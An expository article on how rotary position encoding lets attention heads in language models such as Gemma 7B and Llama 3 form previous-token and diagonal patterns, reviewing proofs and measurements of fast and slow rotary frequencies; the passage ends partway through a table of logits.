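# Fast and slow rotary frequencies in previous-token attention

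## Attention heads, previous-token heads and rotary encoding

Most open language models track word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). Inside attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, RoPE rotates pairs of numbers by angles that grow with a word's position. Each pair rotates at its own frequency, some quickly and others hardly at all. In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and found that heads which attend only to the current or preceding word rely on the fastest pairs, although the slowest pairs are by far the largest in the model as a whole. They suspected that the slow pairs are used to match words by content. If this pattern holds across models, the frequencies a head uses give a quick first clue to what it does.

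### Queries, keys and attention weights

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, preceded by a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. In the sentence "The cat sat down", for example, each word might be one token. For every token, the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which each layer updates. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value.

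To set how much "sat" draws from each token, the head takes the dot product of the query of "sat" with each token's key. The result is the logit, a single number that is high when query and key point the same way. (Models also divide it by the square root of the query's length in coordinates, a constant that Barbero and colleagues drop from their formulas and that changes nothing below.) The softmax then turns the logits into attention weights that add up to one. With $a_{i,j}$ for the logit between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the weight is

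$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(a_{i,j})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(a_{i,l})}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask removes every later token. A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to it in advance, so "sat" can attend to BOS, "The", "cat" and itself, but not to "down". The head's output at "sat" is the average of these four tokens' values, weighted by the $\alpha$'s.

Suppose the four logits are 1, 0, 5 and 1. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 1, 148 and 2.7, so "cat" gets 96% of the weight. A lead of four in the logits therefore makes the head's output at "sat" almost a copy of the value at "cat".

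### What a previous-token head is for

In a previous-token head, each token attends to the one before it, so "down" attends to "sat", "sat" to "cat" and "cat" to "The". On a grid of attention weights with a row for each query and a column for each key, such a head appears as a bright line one step below the diagonal. A diagonal head, in which each token attends almost only to itself, appears as a line on the diagonal.

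A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation, which is useful because later layers can use that information. Researchers who study circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a recognisable computation, know it best as the first half of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. For example, given "The cat sat down. The cat", this circuit could help the model predict "sat".

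1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about "cat" into the vector at the first "sat".
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the second "cat". This query matches keys that carry the note "preceded by cat", so the head attends to the first "sat" and copies it forward as the prediction.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies the circuit in a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, explains why one layer cannot do this. Before the first step, the vectors at the first "sat" and the second "cat" share nothing that a query and key could match on. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call the two parts the forwarding head and the feature-matching head.

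Previous-token heads also appear in larger circuits. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced how models learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the study lists seven previous-token heads among those that causally matter, all of them in layers 27 to 30. At the answer token, one of the seven attends to the equals sign of a neighbouring example instead of the one just before the answer, so a head that attends to the previous token on most text can behave differently within a circuit.

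A previous-token head has to pick out the token one step back, but the dot product of a plain query and key contains no information about position. In the first layer, the key of "cat" is the same vector whether "cat" is one place back or fifty. Attention without position encoding is called NoPE. The causal mask gives a NoPE model some indirect information about order, because later tokens can attend to more of the text than earlier ones, but most models encode position more directly.

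### Rotation, pair by pair

Earlier encodings mostly marked a token's position by adding something to its vector. In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced RoPE, which rotates the query and the key instead, so that the logit depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. RoPE splits the query and the key, each of $d$ coordinates, into $d/2$ rotary pairs, and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, it turns the arrow of pair $\ell$ through the angle $i\,\omega_\ell$, where $\omega_\ell$ is that pair's fixed frequency in radians per token.

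Write $\rho(\omega)$ for a turn through $\omega$ radians and $R$ for the matrix that turns all the pairs at once by their one-token angles. The logit becomes

$$a_{i,j} = (R^{i} q_i)^\top (R^{j} k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2} \big(q_i^{(\ell)}\big)^\top \rho(\omega_\ell)^{\,j-i}\, k_j^{(\ell)}$$

The second expression follows because transposing a rotation reverses it, so $i$ turns backwards and $j$ turns forwards leave $j-i$ turns forwards. The logit is a sum of separate contributions from each pair because $R$ never mixes one pair with another.

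A pair's contribution has a simple shape. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and shifts the angle by $\omega_\ell$ for every token of distance. So if $m = i-j$ is the distance back from query to key,

$$a_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2} A_\ell \cos(\omega_\ell\, m + \varphi_\ell)$$

where the amplitude $A_\ell$ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's, and the phase $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle from the key's arrow to the query's before any rotation. Cheng and colleagues use this form in their analysis. Amplitude and phase come from the two tokens; distance enters only through $\omega_\ell m$. Every pair therefore adds a cosine wave over distance to the logit, and the phase fixes where the wave has its crest. (A head that prefers the previous token needs the crests to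 meet at a distance of one.)

RoPE itself contributes only relative distance. In deeper layers, though, the query and key may already contain positional information from earlier layers, which counts as content in the formula.

The frequencies are not learned. Su and colleagues set them in a geometric series, and later models have kept the formula while changing its base $b$:

$$\omega_\ell = b^{-2(\ell-1)/d}, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, d/2$$

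Pair 1 always turns one radian per token, and the last pair turns roughly $1/b$ radians per token. The wavelength, $2\pi/\omega_\ell$, is the number of tokens a pair takes to complete a full turn.

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the model, gives Gemma 7B heads of 256 coordinates, or 128 pairs. The model's base is 10,000. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a width of 4,096, 32 heads and a base of 500,000 for Llama 3 8B, so each head has 128 coordinates, or 64 pairs. The last column of the table counts turns over 8,192 tokens, the context length Google used to train Gemma.

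| Model | Pair | Frequency (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| Gemma 7B | 65 | 0.01 | 628 | 13 |
| Gemma 7B | 128 | 0.00011 | 58,000 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33 | 0.0014 | 4,400 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 0.0000025 | 2.6 million | 0.003 |

The first pair rotates at the same speed in both models, but from one pair to the next the wavelength grows by about 7% in Gemma and about 23% in Llama 3. As a result, Gemma has 39 pairs with a wavelength under 100 tokens, while Llama 3 has only 14. Comparisons between models should use frequencies rather than pair numbers, because the same pair can have very different wavelengths. Pair 33, for example, has a wavelength of 63 tokens in Gemma and 4,400 in Llama 3.

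The code of many models does not pair neighbouring coordinates, as the formula suggests it would, and this can cause measurement errors. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that all four models it tests, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, pair coordinate $j$ with coordinate $j + d/2$. In a Llama 3 head, the first pair is coordinates 0 and 64, with coordinates numbered from zero. A plot of raw coordinates from left to right would therefore run through the frequencies twice.

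Llama 3.1's slow wavelengths are longer than those in the table. The configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) keeps the base of 500,000 but adds a rescaling with a factor of 8 and an original length of 8,192 tokens. Pairs with wavelengths below 2,048 tokens are unchanged, those above 8,192 turn eight times more slowly, and those in between are slowed by a smaller factor. The fast frequencies, which previous-token heads are thought to use, are therefore the same in Llama 3 and 3.1.

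### Fast and slow depend on the distance

With an amplitude of 2 and a phase of zero, pair 1 contributes 2 to the logit at distance zero, 1.08 at distance one, −0.83 at distance two and −1.98 at distance three, so it separates neighbouring tokens sharply. With the same amplitude and phase, Gemma's pair 65 takes these values at distances of 0, 100, 200 and 300. Its contribution changes by less than 0.001 between the current token and the one three places back, so it is effectively constant for a head that must pick out the previous token. But it varies enough to help a head distinguish a token 50 places back from one 350 places back.

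Whether a pair counts as fast or slow therefore depends on the distance considered. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, with Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns over a window of 32,768 tokens and the slowest about a hundredth of one. They define a pair as high-frequency if its frequency multiplied by the context length exceeds a threshold, so the same pair in the same model can fall below the threshold in a prompt of 8,000 tokens and above it in one of 128,000. A previous-token head has to distinguish a distance of one token from two or three, and over distances that short, only the pairs in the first part of the table count as fast under any definition.

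### Does RoPE weaken attention with distance?

For some years, the usual explanation of RoPE's success was "long-term decay", which had little to do with individual frequencies. Su and colleagues argued that their choice of frequencies makes the dot product shrink as two tokens move apart, which fits the intuition that distant words are less related. People who raised the base from 10,000 to 500,000 justified it as a way to slow this decay in long texts. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, still states that rotation strictly reduces attention with distance, and gives this as the reason some models attend less to an image as their answers grow longer.

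*RoFormer* proves the weaker result that an upper bound on the size of the logit tends to fall with distance. Its derivation obtains this bound by rearranging the sum over pairs. *CoPE* (2026) also states the original claim as one about the bound. A falling bound barely constrains a logit that stays far below it, and this bound is loose. For a query and key made entirely of ones, with 128 pairs, the bound at distance zero is more than sixty times the actual logit.

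Barbero and colleagues tested the decay directly by computing logits for artificial query and key vectors at increasing distances. The logit decayed when every entry of both vectors was one, but not when they drew the entries at random from a Gaussian distribution.

This is because, in the cosine form, all-ones vectors give every wave the same amplitude and zero phase, so the waves all peak at distance zero and drift out of step as the distance grows. With Gemma's frequencies, the sum falls to about two thirds of its peak at ten tokens and below half at a hundred. Random vectors have random phases, so their waves have no common peak at distance zero from which the sum would decay.

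Barbero and colleagues also prove that for independent standard Gaussian queries and keys, the expected logit is zero at every distance. This would be true even without positional encoding, but their proof also implies a stronger result. Rotating a standard Gaussian vector gives another standard Gaussian vector, so the whole distribution of logits, including its spread, is the same at every distance. In a further test, they drew one random query and one random key and repeated them along the sequence. The logits again showed no clear decay, so the decay in the all-ones case comes from the perfect alignment of query and key rather than from their staying constant.

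Neither kind of vector closely resembles what a trained model produces. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) finds that in Llama 3 the queries and keys of a head form tight clusters away from the origin, in roughly opposite directions. For most keys, the logit of such a query therefore starts near its minimum, and rotation from a minimum can only raise it. Barbero and colleagues note more generally that the decay argument considers only queries and keys that start out aligned, while the dot product of misaligned ones can grow with distance.

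The old belief that RoPE makes attention decay with distance is partly true. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a decay for slowly rotating dimensions alone, but it is much weaker than in encodings that subtract a distance penalty, and over many layers the causal mask works against it by increasing the influence of early tokens. *CoPE* describes another loss, in which the advantage of a key similar to the query over a random key shrinks with distance. This is close to the all-ones case, because a similar key is by definition aligned with the query. Decay therefore describes fairly well what happens to a content match that starts out aligned across the pairs, but it is a poor description of RoPE's effect on attention in general.

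A head's logit can also peak at a distance other than zero. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key whose logit is highest at that distance. They construct this key by rotating each pair of the query's coordinates by the angle that RoPE will undo over that many tokens.

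## How fast pairs produce a sharp previous-token peak

A logit that peaks one token back is not enough to make a previous-token head. The softmax gives every token some weight, so if the peak is low, the head's output is a mixture of many tokens' values. Barbero and colleagues therefore define the pattern by the weight that the previous token receives. A head can learn a previous-token pattern if, for any error $\varepsilon > 0$ and any fixed length $N$, some choice of queries and keys gives

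$$\alpha_{i,i-1} > 1-\varepsilon \qquad \text{for every position } 2 \le i \le N$$

For a diagonal pattern, the condition is $\alpha_{i,i} > 1-\varepsilon$. For a previous-token pattern with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a length of 8,192, every token after the first must put at least 99% of its attention weight on the token before it, whatever the text.

The length has to be fixed in advance because attention spreads over more tokens in a longer text. A token whose logit is 5 higher than every other token's gets 98% of the attention weight when there are three others, but less than 2% when there are 8,000. A longer text or a smaller error may therefore require larger queries and keys, which the definition allows.

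### Why a NoPE head fails on a repeated word

Without position encoding, no choice of queries and keys meets the definition. The proof by Barbero and colleagues needs only a text of three tokens: BOS followed by the same word twice, say "no no". In the first layer, the two copies of "no" have the same vector and therefore the same key. The query at the second copy (position 3) then has equal logits with both copies, $a_{3,2} = a_{3,3}$, and the weight on the previous token is

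$$\alpha_{3,2} = \frac{\exp(a_{3,2})}{\exp(a_{3,1}) + 2\exp(a_{3,2})} = \frac{1}{2 + \exp(a_{3,1} - a_{3,2})} < \frac{1}{2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{3,3}$ has the same value, so the head meets neither definition for any error below one half. With $n$ copies in a row, no copy can get a weight above $1/n$.

On ordinary text, a NoPE head's attention can still look diagonal. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) plots attention in the first layer of a 24-layer model trained without position encoding. Most tokens attend to themselves, though some function words, such as "the" and "and", attend to the start of the sentence. The paper takes this as proof that the model is aware of the newest token's position. Matching by content would produce the same pattern, since a query can match the key of its own word and most words don't repeat nearby. A previous-token head in the first layer can't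 rely on content in this way, because the query for "sat" is computed from a vector that contains nothing about the preceding word, "cat".

The impossibility holds for a single head in isolation, as Barbero and colleagues state it. It assumes that the two copies of "no" reach the head as identical vectors. In deeper layers the vectors can differ, because the causal mask in earlier layers lets the second copy attend to one more token than the first. The first copy averages over BOS and itself, while the second averages over BOS and both copies of "no", so BOS has a smaller share of the second average and the two outputs differ.

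Later layers can build on that difference. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a NoPE model can write each token's absolute position into its vector, and that all later layers can then use relative distance. Barbero and colleagues think this proof has limited practical use because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network exists but not that training will find it.

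Trained models do learn something like this. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) describes a small network trained to predict a token's position, out of 1,024, from its vector after each layer of a NoPE model. The network did no better than chance at the first layer, but within four layers the vectors contained usable information about position. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, similarly concludes that one-layer models need position encodings to detect word order, while deeper ones do not.

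A stricter result covers NoPE models of any depth, but only if they must work at every length with fixed-precision numbers. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that such models can check whether a symbol occurred earlier, but not whether it is exactly one place back. The models cannot even decide, for strings of every length, whether the last letter is an "a". This is compatible with the 2023 theorem, which concerns texts up to some maximum length. A BOS token makes neighbouring positions differ, but the difference shrinks as the text grows, and at fixed precision it eventually rounds to zero.

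### Giving the key a head start of one token

RoPE removes the obstacle because it turns the two copies of "no" by different angles. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that even when every input token is the same, a RoPE head gives unequal weights at some position, except in degenerate cases. Unequal weights do not yet make a sharp peak, though. For that, Barbero and colleagues give an explicit construction:

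1. Choose any nonzero vector $\psi$ and use it as the query at every position, so $q_i = \psi$.
2. Make every key the same vector turned forward by one token's rotation, so $k_j = R\psi$.
3. Apply RoPE as usual. The query at position $i$ becomes $R^i\psi$, and the key at position $j$ becomes $R^j R\psi = R^{j+1}\psi$.

The two vectors coincide exactly when $j + 1 = i$, which is to say at the previous token. In the cosine form, each pair has amplitude $\|\psi^{(\ell)}\|^2$ and phase $-\omega_\ell$, so at a distance of $m$ tokens the logit is

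$$a_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2} \|\psi^{(\ell)}\|^2 \cos\big(\omega_\ell (m-1)\big)$$

All the waves have a crest at $m = 1$, but pair 1's wave has no other crest at a whole number of tokens. Pair 1 turns one radian per token, and since π is irrational, no nonzero whole number of radians is a whole number of full turns. So if pair 1 has nonzero amplitude, every token other than the previous one has a strictly lower logit.

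Lengthening $\psi$ makes the peak sharp. There are finitely many distances among the first $N$ positions, so the previous token's logit exceeds every other logit by at least some positive gap. Doubling the length of $\psi$ multiplies every gap by four. As $\psi$ grows, the exponentials of the other logits therefore vanish relative to that of the previous token, whose weight goes to one. A RoPE head can thus meet the definition for any error and any fixed length.

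Omitting the extra turn in the second step gives a diagonal head. Using $r$ turns instead of one ($k_j = R^r\psi$) moves the peak to distance $r$ without changing its shape. A head that picks out the token exactly 500 places back, rather than 499 or 501, therefore needs the logit to change as rapidly as it does in a previous-token head.

Because every query is the same and every key is the same, the content of the text does not affect the attention weights. A trained head can only approximate this, because its queries and keys come from token vectors that differ from word to word. In positional heads, however, the queries and keys are nearly constant.

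### Why one pair is not enough

Suppose that only pair 1 has nonzero amplitude, $A$. The score of a token $s$ places from the target is then $A(1 - \cos s)$ below the peak. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) calls this quantity, for any frequency, "positional contrast". For the target's two neighbours it is 0.46$A$, more than any other pair in the model would give at the same amplitude.

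Further back, the logit returns almost to its peak at some distances. Six tokens beyond the target it is at 96% of the peak, because six radians is only 0.28 short of a full turn. At 44 tokens it reaches 99.98%, because 44 radians is only 0.018 more than seven full turns. At 710 tokens it comes within two billionths of the peak, because 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns. In a text slightly longer than 710 tokens, $A$ would have to be about 2.5 billion to keep 99% of the weight on the previous token. Even that would fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where the cosine of 710 rounds to exactly one.

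So the guarantee from irrational rotations depends on exact arithmetic. Jerad and colleagues replace it with a "certified range": the longest text over which the target leads every other token by so much that the rivals' exponentials round to zero. For a single pair with frequency $g$ and amplitude $C$, the lead over $L$ tokens is

$$C\,\Big(1 - \max_{1 \le n \le L} \cos(g\,n)\Big)$$

and it can only shrink as $L$ grows, because longer texts bring in closer near-repeats.

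They also tested whether trained models gain such a bounded ability. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols to decide whether a string ends in "a", then tested them on strings of up to 500. On average, RoPE models stayed error-free up to a greater length than NoPE models at six of the seven bases. The exception was 10,000, the base Gemma 7B uses, where the RoPE models averaged 45.5 symbols, barely above the training limit of 40. On a task that depends on the first symbol instead of the last, NoPE did better than RoPE at every base. The construction proves that suitable queries and keys exist, but training in these experiments did not reliably find ones that work on longer strings.

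Near-repeats appear in attention maps as extra lines parallel to the diagonal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, derive that the lines are one wavelength apart when one pair dominates the logit. To check this, they took a key in a Qwen2.5 model whose attention map had a single diagonal and whose largest component was in a pair with a wavelength of over two million tokens. When they moved this component to much faster pairs, evenly spaced diagonals appeared. Lowering the base from 1,000,000 to 100,000, which speeds up the pair, brought the diagonals closer together.

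A pair that takes two million tokens to complete a rotation adds practically the same amount to the logit of every nearby token, and the softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits. If queries and keys are nearly constant, as Yang and colleagues find for such heads, the single diagonal must come from smaller components in faster pairs. The pair with the largest components can therefore contribute almost nothing to the shape of the head's peak.

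### Adding up the 64 pairs of Llama 3

Now give all 64 pairs of a Llama 3 head the same amplitude $A$. At the previous token every cosine is one, so the logit is 64$A$. The closest rivals are the current token and the one two places back. Each is one token from the target, and since $\cos(-\omega) = \cos(\omega)$, both fall short by

$$A \sum_{\ell=1}^{64} \big(1 - \cos \omega_\ell\big), \qquad \omega_\ell = 500{,}000^{-(\ell-1)/64}$$

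The last two columns of the table are in units of $A$.

| Pair | Frequency (radians per token) | Contribution to the lead | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.314 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.212 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.143 | 1.128 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.095 | 1.224 |
| 6 | 0.359 | 0.064 | 1.287 |
| 7 | 0.292 | 0.042 | 1.330 |
| 8 | 0.238 | 0.028 | 1.358 |
| 9 to 32 | 0.194 to 0.0017 | 0.056 | 1.414 |
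| 33 to 64 | 0.0014 to 0.0000025 | 0.000003 | 1.414 |

The previous token's attention score exceeds its neighbours' by about 1.41$A$. The four fastest pairs account for 80% of that gap, and the eight fastest for 96%. The contributions fall off quickly because $1 - \cos\omega$ is close to $\omega^2/2$ for small angles, so a pair that turns half as fast contributes about a quarter as much.

With $A = 4$, the lead is 5.66, and each of the two neighbours has $\exp(-5.66) \approx 0.0035$ times the weight of the previous token. The token three places back falls short by 4.87$A$, or 19.5, which leaves it with a few billionths. All the others fall short by at least 8.6$A$ and are negligible even in a text of 8,192 tokens. The previous token therefore gets

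$$\frac{1}{1 + 2 \times 0.0035} \approx 99.3\%$$

The slower 32 pairs could in principle produce the same lead on their own, but they would need an amplitude of 5.66 / 0.00000297, or about 1.9 million. Once we include the division by the square root of 128 that models apply to the logit, an amplitude of 4 requires arrows of length 6.7 in each pair of the query and key, while an amplitude of 1.9 million requires arrows of length 4,600.

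Wu and colleagues call a failure to separate adjacent positions "positional insensitivity". They measure it by dividing the change in the logit over one token of distance by the square root of the sum of the squared amplitudes. At the peak of the example, this ratio is 0.18 for all 64 pairs together and about 0.0000005 for the slower half.

For Gemma 7B, which has more fast pairs, the same calculation gives a lead of 3.57$A$. An amplitude of about 1.6 in each pair would be enough to give the same weight of 99.3%.

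### What the slower pairs add

In the table, the pairs after pair 8 contribute little to separating the target from its two neighbours, but these slower pairs also prevent near-repeats of the peak far from the target.

Six tokens beyond the target, pair 1 is back at 96% of its peak, but the sum over all 64 pairs is still 11.9$A$ below its maximum. At 44 tokens, it is 21$A$ below. At any distance of more than six tokens from the target, up to Llama 3's context length, the pairs that have not yet completed their first turn together fall short by almost 12$A$, regardless of the faster pairs. This shortfall protects the peak from rival tokens, and it comes from slower pairs as the distance grows. For a rival 1,000 tokens away, it comes from pair 26 onwards.

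A head that uses only a few fast pairs lacks this protection. With the four fastest pairs at $A = 4$ and nothing in the others, the previous token still scores 4.5 higher than each neighbour. But if the four pairs' angles are spread evenly at large distances, then at the end of an 8,192-token text the near-repeats together have about 15 times the previous token's weight, leaving it about 6% of the attention. With the eight fastest pairs, the previous token keeps around 70% even at 131,072 tokens.

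Near-repeats of the peak must eventually occur, however many pairs there are. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have logits arbitrarily close to the highest one, whatever the frequencies. If each pair's circle is divided into small arcs, the angles at any position fall into one of finitely many combinations of arcs. Since there are infinitely many positions, some combination must recur infinitely often. Two positions with the same combination have nearly the same angles in every pair, so moving back from the peak by the distance between them hardly changes the logit and gives a near-repeat.

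A previous-token head therefore cannot be sharp at all lengths, so the definition needs a fixed $N$. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem places little practical limit on a head that uses all its pairs. With 100 arcs per circle and 64 pairs, there are $10^{128}$ combinations, so the first near-repeat could lie far beyond the end of any possible text. They also derive a second bound that depends on how many pairs matter and is much lower when only a few do.

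Du and colleagues look most closely at a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. This head actively uses only 7 of its 64 pairs. They ran the model on 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens each, and the head's attention map shows the bright line one step below the diagonal along with many faint parallel lines, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals. The previous token gets more weight than the tokens around it, but even at the 95th percentile of positions its weight is only about 16%, against 6% for the token two places back. This is far from the formal definition, which at an error of 0.01 would require 99% at every position. The head's low weights are closer to the example with four pairs than to the one with 64.

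Du and colleagues then removed the repeats by setting each pair's contribution to zero at distances beyond its wavelength. The ghost lines disappeared. Without retraining, the average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose in four of the five models they tested, including from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The contributions of fast pairs after their first turn are thus mostly dispensable in some models, but the Llama result suggests they are not always noise.

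### From a possible mechanism to a likely one

Fast pairs can separate neighbouring tokens sharply with short query and key vectors, whereas slow pairs would need very long ones. This does not prove that trained models build their previous-token heads from fast pairs, because a head in a deeper layer could use slow pairs to match positional information from earlier layers, as if it were content. A first-layer head has no earlier layers to draw on, so the analysis of a single head in isolation applies to the previous-token head in Gemma 7B's first layer.

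Evidence from trained models supports this explanation. Barbero and colleagues report that the queries and keys of Gemma's positional heads closely resemble those in the paper's construction. Cheng and colleagues also attribute strong lines parallel to the diagonal to the fast pairs.

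## What was measured in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues ran ten Shakespeare quotations through Gemma 7B to find out which rotary pairs it relies on. They measured the length, or norm, of every pair in the queries and keys. Gemma 7B has 28 layers of 16 heads. For each layer, they averaged each pair's length over the quotations and the 16 heads, then plotted the averages from the fastest pair to the slowest. They also plotted the 16 heads of the first layer separately.

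There was some reason to doubt that Gemma 7B would use the fast pairs at all. Inserting one word between two tokens shifts the angle of pair 1 by a full radian, so in a head that matches tokens by content, such a pair contributes something close to random noise.

### Why length is only an upper bound

The measurement relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of a dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. For a single pair,

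$$\big|\big(q_i^{(\ell)}\big)^\top \rho(\omega_\ell)^{\,j-i}\, k_j^{(\ell)}\big| \;\le\; \|q_i^{(\ell)}\|\,\|k_j^{(\ell)}\|$$

The right-hand side is the amplitude $A_\ell$ in the cosine form of the logit. If the query's arrow has length 3 and the key's has length 4, the pair can add anything from −12 to 12. A pair with very short arrows can therefore add very little to the logit, but long arrows don't guarantee a large contribution, because they add nothing when they are at right angles.

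Length is an especially misleading measure of how much a slow pair helps a head tell neighbouring tokens apart. Gemma's pair 118, which has a wavelength of about 28,000 tokens, would need more than 4,000 times the amplitude of pair 1 to have as much influence on the choice between two neighbours with the same key. Pair 118 can still affect the choice between tokens whose keys differ in content, at any distance.

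The plots show queries and keys separately, but the amplitude is a product of one particular query and one particular key. A pair with long queries in some heads and long keys in others would look important in both layer averages, even if its amplitude were small in every head.

Use can also be measured in ways other than length. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* notes that earlier studies reached conflicting findings about fast and slow pairs, and proposes a measure based on entropy.

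### Slow pairs are the longest in every layer

In the plots by Barbero and colleagues, the slow pairs have by far the greatest average length at every layer, in both queries and keys. Fast pairs are visible mainly in the first and last layers. Within individual heads, the length is concentrated in a few narrow bands, most of them at low frequencies.

The sample was only ten short quotations in rather unusual English. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) gives the window as 20 tokens. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so a short window does not distort the measurement directly. But longer and more ordinary text might have produced different queries and keys.

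Oka and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each head, they recorded which pair was longest at each position, and took the pair that was longest most often as the head's band. The average band across all heads and layers of Gemma 7B is close to pair 118 of 128. With an average this high, at most 39 of the model's 448 heads could have their band among the ten fastest pairs.

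The type of text seems to make little difference either. Barbero and colleagues plotted Gemma's queries for an Italian prompt, a Chinese prompt, Python code and additions of two large integers, and found that the patterns differed only slightly. They show this comparison only for queries.

The researchers also measured the value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, and found no clear pattern across the same coordinates. They conclude that RoPE causes the pattern in queries and keys, and that training pushes the lengths of the medium and fast pairs towards zero because those pairs don't help in most heads.

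The value vectors are a useful but limited control. Values have no fast or slow coordinates, so there is no obvious reason for training to favour one end of the vector over the other. The comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from something unrelated to rotation, such as the order in which the model stores its coordinates, but it does not explain why training favours slow pairs. Oka and colleagues add evidence that training produces the pattern. In a small model they trained from scratch, the band was absent after the first pass through the data, had appeared by the sixth, and remained until training ended after 205 passes.

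The longest pair is usually not the slowest, which is a little odd if slow pairs are useful only because they barely rotate. Oka and colleagues suggest that the band forms at the pair whose cosine varies most over the length of a training text, which is the pair that turns through about 3.66 radians over that length. For Gemma's 8,192 tokens, this gives pair 108, which is in the right region but rotates about twice as fast as the pair they found.

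### Heads 5 and 8 of the first layer

An average over 16 heads can hide a head that behaves differently from the rest. If pair 1 had a length of 8 in one head and zero in the other 15, the layer's average would be 0.5. The separate plots for the first layer are therefore more informative than the layer averages.

In these plots, heads 5 and 8 have unusually long fast pairs, especially in the keys. Their attention maps show that both are positional heads. Head 5 is diagonal, and head 8 is a previous-token head. Because the same two heads are unusual in both respects, this is the paper's most direct evidence for a link between fast pairs and positional attention.

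A diagonal head in the last layer also relies mostly on fast pairs. Almost all of its attention falls on the diagonal, even though none of its pairs has an average length above 10. These lengths are reasonable for the mechanism, because the amplitude of 1.6 in the earlier calculation for Gemma needs query and key arrows only about 5 long, even after the model divides the logit by 16, the square root of 256.

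(Anyone who wants to find these heads in the model should be careful with the numbering. Barbero and colleagues call the first layer "Layer 1" and the last "Layer 27". Since Gemma has 28 layers, they seem to count from one in the first case and from zero in the second.)

The attention maps come from short texts, so they cannot show whether the heads stay sharp over thousands of tokens, where near-repeats of the peak could appear. Cheng and colleagues later used prompts of 6,000 tokens and found heads in Gemma that favour a token at most four places back, even when the prompt was a random string of tokens. But their threshold was an average weight of 10%, far below the near-total attention in the formal definition.

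The paper also describes a head that attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe. This head uses fast pairs alongside a slow band, so long fast pairs do not always indicate a purely positional head.

### Did Gemma learn the construction?

Beyond the link with fast pairs, Barbero and colleagues write that Gemma seems to learn something "strikingly similar" to the construction in their proof. In that construction, the query and key coincide after rotation at the distance the head attends to. Their dot product then equals the product of their lengths, the largest value that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows.

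This gives a simple test. For three heads, the paper lists the logits for BOS and the seven tokens after it, along with an upper bound computed from the lengths of the whole query and key:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\;\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|$$

Dividing the logit by the bound gives the cosine of the angle between the rotated query and key. The exact construction would give a cosine of 100%. Two random vectors of 256 coordinates are nearly at right angles, so their cosine would typically be about 6%, positive or negative.

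In the diagonal heads, a token's logit with itself is roughly 70 to 90% of the bound for most tokens. At the third token after BOS, for example, head 5 of the first layer has a logit of 383 against a bound of 484, or 79%. The diagonal head in the last layer reaches a maximum of 91%.

Head 8, the previous-token head, is much further from its bound:

| Token after BOS | Upper bound | Logit for the previous token | Share of the bound | Logit for the current token |
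|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.54 | 31.04 | 41% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 79.13 | 35.31 | 45% | 5.21 |
| 3 | 102.41 | 18.91 | 18% | −1.46 |
| 4 | 61.34 | 19.72 | 32% | 4.23 |
| 5 | 54.54 | 18.96 | 35% | 4.61 |
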